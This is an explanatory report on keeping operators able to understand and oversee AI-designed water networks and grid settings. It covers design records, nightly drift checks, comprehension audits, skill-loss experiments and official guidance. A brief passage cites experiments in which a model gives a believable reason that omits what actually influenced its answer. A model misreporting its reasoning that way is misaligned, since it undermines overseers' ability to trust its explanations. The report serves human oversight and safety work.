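The documentation should include only some of the rejected options, because a search may discard millions of designs. The useful ones are those an operator might have expected, such as a wider pipe, and each should come with the reason it was rejected. Known failure conditions should be described in terms of what an operator can see or do. For example, "if you close pipe 6, junction 7 runs dry" is more useful than "insufficient hydraulic redundancy".

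The documentation should cover the limits of testing as well as the results, so a statement that the design passed 10,000 simulated faults should also name the situations the simulations left out. Finally, each entry should name a person at the operating company who is responsible for it and can explain it. If it lists only a job title, the post can be vacant for a year without anyone noticing that nobody there can explain the entry. The EU AI Act's documentation duties and official guidance on vendor disclosure may help an operator get some of this information from suppliers, but the operator still has to work out how it applies to its own pipes and breakers.

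Here is a sample entry for pipe 8, the 1-inch pipe in the two-loop network. The tool, the dates and the people are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry for pipe 8, junction 5 to junction 7 |
|---|---|
| Warning | Do not count on this pipe as a second supply to junction 7. |
| Design inputs | Lowest pipe cost. At least 30 m of pressure at every junction. One demand pattern of 1,120 m³ an hour, all pipes open, roughness coefficient 130. Fixed layout of eight pipes, 14 available sizes. |
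| Tool and version | PipeSearch 4.2, a genetic algorithm. Run 17 of 30, 3 March 2026. Input file attached. |
| Reason for the size | The layout required a pipe here, so the program chose the cheapest. |
| Options not chosen | No pipe: saves 2,000 units, but the fixed layout ruled it out. 14 inches: part of an 870,000-unit design that allows for a burst. This network cost 419,000. |
| Binding constraints | Smallest size in the catalogue. Junctions 3, 6 and 7 have less than 0.7 m of pressure to spare. |
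| Known failure conditions | With pipe 6 shut, junction 7 needs 200 m³ an hour and gets about 1. Arrange tankers before closing pipe 6. |
| Settings | Valves at both ends normally open. |
| Limits of testing | The program did not test closed pipes, fires or low demand at night. Engineers later calculated the closures by hand. No field test. |
| Owner | Maria Lindqvist, network engineer. Deputy: Tom Adeyemi. Review if demand rises by 1 per cent or anyone alters pipe 6 or 8. |

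The utility can store one copy of the rows that apply to the whole network and link to it, which leaves about five lines to write for each pipe. Writing those lines also helps check the design, because an engineer who has to give a reason for pipe 8 will probably notice that it does very little.

### When the AI keeps revising the settings

Pipe sizes stay the same for decades, but an AI tool may revise relay settings or pump schedules every week. Suppose each weekly revision changes a random 2 per cent of the settings, and nobody updates the record. The share of entries still correct after n weeks is 0.98 to the power n, which is 35 per cent after a year. Of 40 relays, about 14 would still match their documents, and engineers could not tell which ones by reading the file.

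The simplest way to detect this is to have a program read the settings from the relays every night, compare them with the record and report each difference to the entry's owner. The program should read the relays directly because the AI tool's list may show the planned settings rather than the installed ones. Technicians can also check a random sample of entries by hand, including details that software can't read, such as the ratio of a current sensor. If a tenth of the entries are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one wrong entry.

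Comparing settings with the record won't reveal that an assumption behind a setting no longer holds. In the substation example, the transformer relay's multiplier of 0.134 preserves the 0.3-second gap between the relays only for fault currents up to 5,000 amperes. If the transmission company strengthens its network and the possible current rises to 6,000 amperes, the gap shrinks to 0.26 seconds. The nightly comparison finds nothing wrong, because the setting and the record are both still 0.134. If the record states the assumption as a condition, "fault current no higher than 5,000 amperes", software can check that every night too.

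Another approach is to document a permitted range instead of every value. The design authority might approve any pump start level between 2.8 and 3.4 metres after engineers have checked the whole range. The AI can then adjust the level each day, and needs approval only to go outside the range. Operators only have to remember the range, which stays the same from day to day. However, the utility gives up whatever the AI could have saved outside the range, and engineers have to check combinations of settings as well as each range separately.

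### When AI writes the documents

A language model could write all of these entries overnight. The nuclear industry has begun to use AI for much more demanding documents. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that companies need for reactor construction permits and operating licences.

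The developers say that such applications run to thousands of pages and that much of the work is finding, copying and formatting existing material. They say the AI does this part, and engineers check and refine the draft. If so, qualified people would have more time for the safety analysis. An AI can also keep a number consistent across 50 chapters, which is hard for tired engineers.

*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, objects that this misunderstands the purpose of licensing. The documents are meant to be evidence that engineers have worked out whether a plant is safe and why. If a model writes them, a company can have the documents without having done that work. The institute also argues that language models make plausible mistakes, that reviewers tend to trust fluent drafts too readily, and that small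 errors can have serious consequences in a nuclear plant.

The developers rely on human review to catch mistakes, first by the applicant's engineers and then by the regulator. Review can catch a wrong number but is less effective at catching omissions. Humans wrote the documents that omitted the turbine limit and MCAS, so human authorship doesn't guarantee completeness either. The institute's stronger argument is that engineers learn by writing the documents themselves. An engineer who writes the reason for a relay setting has to work it out, while one who approves a paragraph may only have to find it believable. Young's experiments with hints also showed that a model can give a believable reason that leaves out what influenced its answer.

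It makes sense for a utility to divide the work between AI and engineers. AI can compile the settings, part numbers and drawing lists, which software can check against the equipment. It can also search for disagreements, such as those between a turbine manufacturer's manual and the model that the wind farm's owner sent to the grid operator. The engineers responsible for the entries should write the reasons, the warnings and the limits of testing themselves. This is slower, and a company with a large backlog will be tempted to let the AI write everything. An AI draft clearly marked as unchecked is still better than no document at all.

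### Why a complete file can leave operators uninformed

Companies that already use generative AI report trouble tracing its output and understanding the systems built with it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). An engineering lead at a bank called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" because staff copied AI-generated material into their work without recording its origin. The head of a national digital platform, where about 94 per cent of development staff used generative AI daily, worried about "loss of architectural visibility" and the difficulty of finding faults. A practitioner in financial analytics said AI produced large programs with hidden bugs faster than people could keep up.

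Most of the interviewees work on software, and Bosch and colleagues chose them for variety, so their answers don't show how common these problems are. One, however, was a design owner at a renewable energy provider, whose advice on introducing AI was "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". Containing and testing the AI is sensible, but not mentioning it would leave the tool and version out of the design record. An engineer needs those details to have the best chance of finding every setting that a faulty version produced.

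Bosch and colleagues use a single dimension to cover both whether people can reconstruct a decision and whether anyone still understands the whole system. A utility can easily have the first without the second. Suppose a city's network has 5,000 pipes, each with an entry as good as the one for pipe 8. At two minutes per entry, reading the file takes 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, but an operator with a burst main has only a few minutes. A supplier who has disclosed everything can truthfully say that the warning was in the file, even though nobody on the night shift had a realistic chance of finding it.

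Arranging the record by action helps. An operator about to close a valve on pipe 6 should see the warning about junction 7 on that valve's page, without having to know to look up pipe 8. Engineers can generate these pages by simulating every valve closure and noting which customers lose supply. At handover, every operator should read a short list of the places where the drawing is misleading, such as junction 7. The designers should present that list in person and remain available under contract for the first year or so, because they will share some of what they know only when operators ask about something odd.

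Even good information is of limited use if the design leaves people no way to act on it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the fault and the procedure for dealing with it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser back by hand. Flight data indicate that they turned the motor on again shortly before the crash. The instruction to arrange tankers before closing pipe 6 likewise works only if the utility has tankers and someone has checked how long they take to arrive.

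## Testing whether the staff understand the system

The signatures and course certificates that a utility holds after a handover don't show whether the night shift can predict what will happen when a main bursts. A signature proves only that someone received the design record, and a certificate often proves only that the operator attended or could remember the slides the same afternoon.

A manager learns more about what operators understand by asking them to use their knowledge. An operator who understands a network can predict which junctions will lose pressure if a valve closes, find a fault planted in a simulator, and explain why a particular pipe is so narrow. An examiner can check each answer against a calculation or the design record.

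Operators have to take these tests without AI, because people's results with AI are a poor guide to what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which AI help was available only in the middle phase. Participants' scores with AI systematically overestimated their later scores without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so this difference may be because weaker solvers asked more often.

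A long record of approving an AI's recommendations is also weak evidence that staff understand the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that users of AI agents have to pursue their own goal while checking each of the agent's steps, and often can't keep up. An operator who approved 200 pump schedules last year may have understood very few of them.

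### Freezing a simulation to ask questions

Researchers have for decades measured one part of this knowledge, situation awareness, which is knowing what a system is doing now, what that means and what it will do next. These three levels come from a model by Endsley, a human-factors researcher. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) reports that operators with higher situation awareness perform better and make fewer errors, but that testers have no single standard way to measure it.

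Endsley's own method interrupts a simulation. Suppose an operator is running a simulated evening on the two-loop network. Without warning, the simulation freezes and the screens go blank. The examiner then asks:

- What is the pressure at junction 3?
- How far is that above the minimum?
- If demand rises by 5 per cent in the next hour, which junctions will drop below 30 metres?

The examiner compares the answers with the simulator's data. For the last question, the right answer is junctions 3, 6 and 7.

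The simulation freezes at random times so that operators can't prepare. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, a summary of the method, explains that asking questions during the simulation also avoids the problems of later interviews, in which people forget details, reconstruct events and generalise too much. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier but less reliable, since they can't report a gap they don't know about. In two studies, Endsley found no sign that the interruptions changed how people worked or that the limits of memory spoiled their answers.

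The method tests only what operators know about the present and the near future, so an operator could get full marks without knowing why the mains are narrow. The test's correct answers are also only as accurate as the simulator. Staff tested on South Australia's grid models before the blackout could have scored perfectly and still been wrong about what the wind turbines would do.

### What a licence shows

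Some industries already require operators to prove their knowledge. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses individual reactor operators, who must pass a written examination and an operating test, part of it in a simulator. The licence applies to a particular plant, and operators must requalify regularly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation certifies the people who run transmission control rooms, who must pass an examination and keep up their training. The examination covers the general principles of running a grid, so passing it doesn't show that someone knows the relay settings at a particular substation.

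The nuclear licence is therefore the better model for a system designed by AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, caution that such schemes certify knowledge of engineered systems whose theory people understand well, unlike advanced AI models. That is less of a problem for a water utility, because the same well-understood physics governs its pipes whether a person or an AI designed them. A bigger problem is that if an AI tool revises relay settings every week, an operator's knowledge of them can be out of date long before the next examination.

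### What programmers learned with and without AI

There is little direct evidence on whether control-room staff learn less when AI does the design work. The closest controlled experiment studied programmers. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who had used the programming language Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once.

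Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the Trio library, using written instructions and web search. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind the library.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place. A difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could have been chance. However, all 26 people with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

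The largest gap was on the questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, and the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors themselves. To fix several of them, they had to work out how Trio handles simultaneous tasks, which the quiz then tested.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

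| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| A few questions first, then AI wrote the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| AI repeatedly fixed or checked the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Conceptual questions only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Requests for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| AI wrote the code, then the person asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

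The people who asked only conceptual questions did about as well as those without AI and took about as long. The 86 per cent figure comes from two people, so it is very weak evidence. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and better programmers may have preferred to ask questions. Access to AI reduced learning on average in the experiment, but we can't conclude from it that a particular way of using AI would have prevented the loss.

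People who typed out the AI's code by hand did not do notably better than those who pasted it, so making operators retype an AI's settings probably won't teach them much. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. An online test that operators take alone at home is therefore weak evidence of what they know.

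### How far the coding experiment applies to control rooms

The 17-point gap can't serve as an estimate for a water utility. The experiment lasted about an hour, while operators learn a network over months or years. The programmers didn't need to know Trio for their jobs. They also got an error message within seconds when something was wrong, whereas an operator may work for years before a burst pipe exposes a misunderstanding.

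Operators may be worse off than the programmers in one respect, because many of the programmers still wrote some of the code. An operator who receives a finished network from an AI has done none of the design work, and so is closer to the programmers who let the assistant write everything. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with AI agents, which need less human participation than a chat assistant. But operators have always received finished designs from engineers, so AI may take more learning away from the utility's engineers than from its shift staff.

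Other experiments had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who asked for explanations. Those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they lost access to it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance improved immediate results but reduced later results without AI, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

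These studies differ on whether AI helps or harms learning overall, but in most of them, people who asked for explanations or hints retained more than those who asked for answers. A utility could apply this during commissioning by having operators and engineers write down the settings they expect for a new pump before the AI tool shows its own, then ask about the differences. They could also diagnose a few planted faults, since finding errors was the skill that suffered most in the coding experiment.

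### A minimum level of understanding

Nobody needs to know everything about a system, so a test needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the minimum understanding a person in a given role needs to oversee an AI's work properly. A person below the threshold can still approve the work without being able to judge it.

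The threshold consists of three abilities. Verification is finding what is wrong with an AI's output even when it sounds plausible. Reconstruction is working out the reasoning again, under time pressure and without an AI summary. Boundary awareness is recognising when to stop and call someone else. Lin and colleagues argue that strength in one can't make up for weakness in another, so an operator who can explain the whole network but never questions a recommendation falls below the threshold.

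People can meet the standard without doing the whole job by hand. A doctor, for example, has to be able to list the possible causes of a patient's symptoms and notice a contradiction, but need not make every diagnosis without AI. Similarly, an operator would have to know which pipes can replace which others, but would not have to size them.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly rather than gradually. While the AI works, its good results hide what people have forgotten, and the gap shows only when something unusual happens. That is plausible, and the burst main fits the pattern. But the paper supports the claim only by argument, with no experiment to locate the threshold at which oversight fails, and a sudden failure could also result from knowledge that had declined steadily for years. A utility therefore has to choose its own pass mark, because it cannot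 look up the true threshold.

### Comprehension audits for AI laboratories

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a formal audit with consequences. They wrote it for AI laboratories, which report that AI now produces at least three-quarters of their new code.

Their evidence that people are struggling to keep up comes from published AI software. They examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague can review and comment on before it becomes part of the program. Between the two periods, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent.

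| Human review of accepted changes | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed by another person | about 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines of reviewed code | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

The share of changes reviewed hardly fell where the researchers detected no AI. It was lower where they detected AI, although that gap disappears when they give more weight to projects with more contributors. Comments per line fell by more than half in both groups, and were lower still for 42 "fleet" accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. Only about a fifth of those accounts' changes in June 2026 had a human review.

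The monthly figures imply that, leaving out the fleet accounts, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in spring 2026 as in early 2024, but on more than four times as much code, so comments fell relative to the amount of code reviewed. Comments are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer can understand a change and have nothing to say about it. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention" and use it as a reason to test understanding directly.

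In a comprehension audit, independent auditors work inside the laboratory and choose a piece of work to examine, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. They choose some work at random and some because it is important, new or shows warning signs, such as rising output with fewer comments. They study the code and documents without telling the people responsible. Those people then get short notice of a meeting, so they don't have time to learn what they should already know.

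The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. The required depth depends on the subject.

| Required depth | Subjects | What the team has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, decisions made along the way | Someone can answer detailed questions about every important aspect |
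| Familiarity | Main findings and analysis of results | Someone has considered them with proper care |
| Limited | The inside of an AI model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the industry as a whole understands |

An invented example in the paper shows why auditors need to ask follow-up questions. A team built a program that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best result. The team leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks about experiments that stop early, he says the program leaves them out of the ranking. In fact, it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so one that crashed could win. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every change.

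In the other invented example, an engineer gets an odd test result, repeats the test, gets a normal result and can't properly justify ignoring the first one. The team passes, with advice to be more careful, because the engineer understands what he did and what he doesn't know. The audit separates poor judgement from lack of understanding so that people have no reason to hide their mistakes.

Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for closing the gaps, or a failure. A single critical gap results in a failure. The laboratory then can't release anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. An executive is responsible for correcting the problem. After repeated failures, or one failed audit of a critical system, the whole unit loses its permission to release software and has to withdraw affected releases.

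The team can appeal to a review board, which relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that the team gains little from last-minute study before a second one. The restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If the meeting never takes place, the work is also on hold. Individuals face no discipline for failing.

Both the threshold and the audit are proposals. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has used comprehension audits in practice and that the grading rules are immature. They recommend a pilot at a laboratory before the audits become compulsory, and suggest adapting the idea to other industries as a topic for later research.

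### Five questions for a water utility

A water utility can't copy the audit directly. A laboratory can delay a release, but a utility has to keep supplying water even if its staff score badly. The utility's test also has to cover decisions as well as explanations, because an operator who understands the network can still make a poor decision that cuts off customers.

The limited tier is worth keeping. Utility staff don't need to explain why the genetic algorithm tried one set of diameters before another, since they can understand the finished network without knowing this.

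These questions use the 419,000-unit network at normal demand. The figures in the answers come from the same hand calculation as before.

| Question | Model answer |
|---|---|
| 1. A crew has to shut pipe 3 for two hours. Who loses water? | Junctions 4, 6 and 7, which together need 650 m³ an hour. Pipe 4 can bring junction 4 about 40. Almost nothing reaches 6 and 7. |
| 2. Pressure has dropped from 30.5 m to 28.1 at junction 3 and from 33.8 to 29.7 at junction 5. It has risen by 0.4 m at junctions 4, 6 and 7 and not changed at junction 2. What is wrong? | Pipe 4 is shut or blocked. It normally carries about 33 m³ an hour from junction 4 to junction 5. A leak or higher demand would also lower the pressure at junction 2. |
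| 3. The drawing shows two loops. Why can't you rely on them in a burst? | The algorithm minimised pipe cost with every pipe open. Nobody asked it to allow for a burst, so it made pipes 4 and 8 too thin to act as a second supply. |
| 4. The AI tool recommends shutting pipe 7 at noon and reports that pipe 4 will supply junction 5. Do you agree? | No. Junction 5 needs 270 m³ an hour, and pipe 4 can bring it at most about 65, with no pressure left at the taps. |
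| 5. A builder wants to connect homes that will use 20 m³ an hour at junction 6. The network has run well all year. Can you approve it? | No. Junctions 6 and 7 would drop just below 30 m. The request has to go to the design authority. |

Questions 1 to 3 test reconstruction, question 4 tests verification, and question 5 tests boundary awareness. Operators may use the drawing, the list of pipe sizes and a calculator, but no AI. The examiner should ask the questions one at a time, because question 4 gives a hint about question 3. Shen and Tamkin had to split their quiz into separate pages after seeing participants work out answers by comparing questions.

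Each answer earns one point for the right conclusion and one for a sound reason. The reason does not need exact figures, so "pipe 4 is far too thin" is enough for question 4. The pass mark is 8 out of 10. Anyone who reaches a wrong conclusion on question 1, 4 or 5 fails whatever their total, because acting on that conclusion could leave customers without enough water.

The utility should try the questions on experienced network engineers and on new recruits before using them. If both groups do equally well on a question, that question doesn't measure knowledge of the network. If the engineers do badly, the question may be unclear or the expected answer may be wrong. Operators also need a way to challenge a result, because they may know about a valve or connection that is missing from the drawing. In that case the utility should correct the drawing and give the operator the points.

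A shift that fails has to pass a new test within a month. Until it does, someone who has passed has to join the shift or be on call, and approve any valve closure. The utility also stops accepting AI-designed changes to that part of the network. The operators keep their pay and jobs, because otherwise they would have good reason to hide what they don't know.

A second failure goes to the board. If the AI has been changing pump or valve settings, the utility returns to the last settings that the staff could explain, provided those settings are still safe. If several shifts fail the same question, the cause is probably the training, the record or the design. Keeping an operator responsible for a network that nobody has enabled her to understand mainly provides someone to blame. For cases in which people can't reach the necessary understanding, Lin and colleagues give the options of redesigning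 the system, narrowing the person's role or giving the responsibility to someone able to carry it. For this network, that could mean widening pipe 4, requiring an engineer's approval for every closure, or making the design authority answerable for closures.

### Cost, rehearsed answers and shared knowledge

The full audit takes a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the laboratory's staff. Each audit would take about 45 auditor hours, mostly for reading code and preparing. A town's water company couldn't spend that much time on every change.

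The five questions take much less time because the calculations are simple and the same network can be used for every shift. If 12 operators each spend 45 minutes on the test twice a year, it takes 18 hours of their time and 18 of the examiner's. Writing and checking new questions might take another four days, which brings the total to about 70 hours a year. A simulator exercise with planted faults would take more time, so the utility could reserve it for parts of the network where a mistake would affect the most people. Even 70 hours is hard to find in a company with five engineers, and a manager who has never seen a serious burst may think it a waste.

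Operators will also tell each other the questions, so by the second shift everyone may know that the answer to question 2 is pipe 4. The examiner can change the pipe, the demand or the faulty gauge and recalculate the answer in seconds with hydraulic software. Follow-up questions also help, because someone who has memorised "junctions 4, 6 and 7" will struggle to say what would happen if pipe 4 were 16 inches wide.

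Last-minute study is less of a problem for a utility than for a laboratory. The laboratory's auditors want to know whether people understood the work when they approved it, so learning it afterwards doesn't count. A utility mainly needs operators who understand the network now, so a test does some good if it leads them to spend an evening tracing pipes on the drawing, though the benefit lasts only until they forget. The exception is the engineer who approved the AI's design, because it matters whether she understood it at the time. The utility should test her before construction starts, while it can still choose wider pipes.

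The hardest objection is that no single person knows everything about a large system. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, so their audit requires only that someone on the team can answer each important question. That works for a laboratory, where colleagues can meet the next day, but when a main bursts at three in the morning, the person who knows about pipe 4 may be asleep or on holiday.

A utility can therefore test each shift as a group under the conditions it would face at night. The operators may consult one another and call the on-call engineer, but an answer counts only if it arrives before they would have to close the valve. If the engineer explains question 3 within ten minutes, the shift has access to that knowledge. If only one engineer can ever answer it, the utility should train a deputy before that engineer leaves. This weakness would not show up in individual scores.

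## Keeping knowledge alive while the system runs

Operators who pass a test in March may know less by September, especially if the AI has run the pumps well all summer. People keep knowledge by using it, and operators get little practice when they seldom have to step in. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary automation in process plants, cockpits and laboratory simulations, and much of it predates the AI tools utilities are now buying.

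### Why a good system weakens its operators

The classic account of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators, who have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Monitoring therefore has to be done by an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators write readings in a log is a weak remedy for inattention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

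Taking over is harder still, because the skill it requires fades without use. Experienced process operators can move a plant to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. Operators who have lost the skill also find it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy handling.

Operators' knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no time for this, and probably needs more skill than usual because something is already wrong with the plant.

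Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The first utilities to use AI may likewise rely on staff who learned the network without it. If so, a smooth takeover from the AI by those staff in 2026 is weak evidence of how their successors will manage in 2046.

### What the experiments found

Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested part of it by giving people an expert system, an early kind of AI that applies written rules, for a navigation task. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. How much control they had kept mattered, most likely because people process information more passively when they accept a system's decisions than when they make the decisions themselves.

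Later experiments suggest that automation tends to help while it works and to hurt when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA [degree of automation] Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to tall trees, which fall harder than short ones. Their main evidence is a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of each system from less to more automated, then checked whether people's results rose or fell with automation. A correlation of +1 means that results always rose as automation increased, and −1 means that they always fell.

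| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistent the pattern was, but a utility can't use them to predict how much worse its operators would perform. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analyse a situation with systems that also choose the action. At a pumping station, the first kind might forecast tonight's demand, while the second would also write tonight's schedule. In these experiments, the correlation was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, although the second figure comes from only two of the six. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness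 and workload* (1999) similarly found that people in a simulated control task recovered better from a failure if they had still been doing part of the work.

Students took part in most of the 18 experiments, and a laboratory session is too short to show what an operator forgets over five years. The results therefore support Bainbridge's point about losing track of the process better than her point about losing skills.

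Professionals may also cope better than students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. The automation guided operators through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The study had only eight crews per condition and did not measure routine performance. The operators' ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved. The most important objection is that a valve in the plant failed while the automation kept working, whereas the effect concerns failures of the automation itself. They concluded that the question remains open for real workplaces.

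That objection separates two emergencies a water utility might face. If a main bursts while the AI is working properly, the AI may well help the operator choose which valves to close. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe found that people doing a complex control task reported less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods. If the AI's own plan caused the trouble, the operator has to recognise the plan is wrong and manage without it. The evidence of harm mostly concerns the second emergency, and practice should concentrate on it.

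### Grids where only some operators have AI

An operator can also lose track of a system because somebody else has automated part of it. RAND, an American research organisation, ran thousands of simulations of a power grid with several operators, gradually giving AI to more of them. The grid performed well at first, but its performance began to slip once enough operators had AI. Operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to understand and respond to the unexpected moves.

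Suppose a neighbouring company's AI disconnects a power line for a good reason that nobody across the border could guess. Power shifts onto the operator's lines. She corrects for it, which changes the conditions the AI was responding to, so it acts again. Both may be making sensible decisions, but she becomes less able to predict what will happen next. RAND's result came from thousands of runs in which the operators were presumably simulated too, so it can't show how quickly real people would adapt. It does suggest that grid companies should explain unusual actions when they notify their neighbours of them. RAND recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system.

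Doing without AI has drawbacks too. RAND also modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that AI control of heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent.

Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 grid operators in the Nordic countries. The operators said that an increasingly volatile grid needs more active balancing, and they considered automation essential. But they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because they had already dealt with too many tools and outdated systems. Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, but a utility could ask its own staff the same questions in an afternoon.

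Some grid companies want AI to advise operators directly. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a proposed assistant that would recommend ways to relieve overloaded lines and learn from operators' feedback. The team includes staff of the French and Dutch grid companies RTE and TenneT. At present, grid engineers look for solutions themselves and check them in simulations, which takes time but keeps them familiar with the network. An assistant that does the searching would remove some of the daily practice that maintains this familiarity. Mussi and colleagues want such systems to preserve human skills, and their paper sets out requirements and research questions. A trial would have to establish whether operators who use the assistant still perform well without it.

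### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The most detailed official advice on this subject dates from December 2025. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, led the writing, joined by seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice covers AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and breakers.

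Much of the advice concerns what utilities should get from suppliers. Contracts should require suppliers to detail a product's AI features, including where they host the models. Suppliers should also disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The utility should be able to disable AI features under agreed conditions. It should also ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, because the supplier's cloud service could fail during the same storm that damages the network.

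The agencies recommend that utilities keep an inventory of every AI component in the plant and of anything that relies on one. Utilities should log the AI's inputs and outputs, distinguishing its actions from those of people and other machines. Where AI changes the control logic, they should build in points at which a person has to intervene, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a second sensor. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, and state that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in the plant.

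The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need during a failure. They recommend training people to check the AI's output by other means, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. A worker who touches a pump casing can tell that the pump is running even if the screen shows otherwise. Utilities should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's output falls below a required performance or safety standard.

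This is a good list for a purchasing department, but it leaves the utility to decide how often staff should practise and how many minutes they need to take over. It is voluntary, unlike the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It applies to AI in the running system, so it covers a tool that schedules the pumps every day but offers little help with pipe sizes that an algorithm chose ten years ago.

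### How much time a person has

A promise that staff can always take over means little until somebody compares the time until harm with the time a person needs to notice, understand and act. Mussi and colleagues use a related quantity, the "last time to decide", defined as the deadline minus the time the action takes to have an effect.

This example uses invented figures. At 6 pm the water in a town's tank is 3 metres deep. The tank has a floor area of 100 square metres and customers draw 200 cubic metres an hour, so the level falls by 2 metres an hour while the pump is off. Customers lose their supply if the level drops below half a metre. The tank's level sensor has stuck at 3 metres, so the AI keeps the pump off.

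The water has 2.5 metres to fall, which takes 75 minutes, so the deadline is 7.15 pm. At 6.45, when the real level reaches 1.5 metres, a separate pressure gauge at the outlet triggers an alarm. Because the operator has not been following the pumps, she needs 20 minutes to work out what is wrong, which is within the range Bainbridge gives for getting a feel for a process. The remote controls work only through the AI, so a technician has to drive to the pumping station and start the pump by hand, which takes 25 minutes. The pump starts at 7.30, 15 minutes too late. To meet the deadline, the operator had to send the technician by 6.50, five minutes after the alarm.

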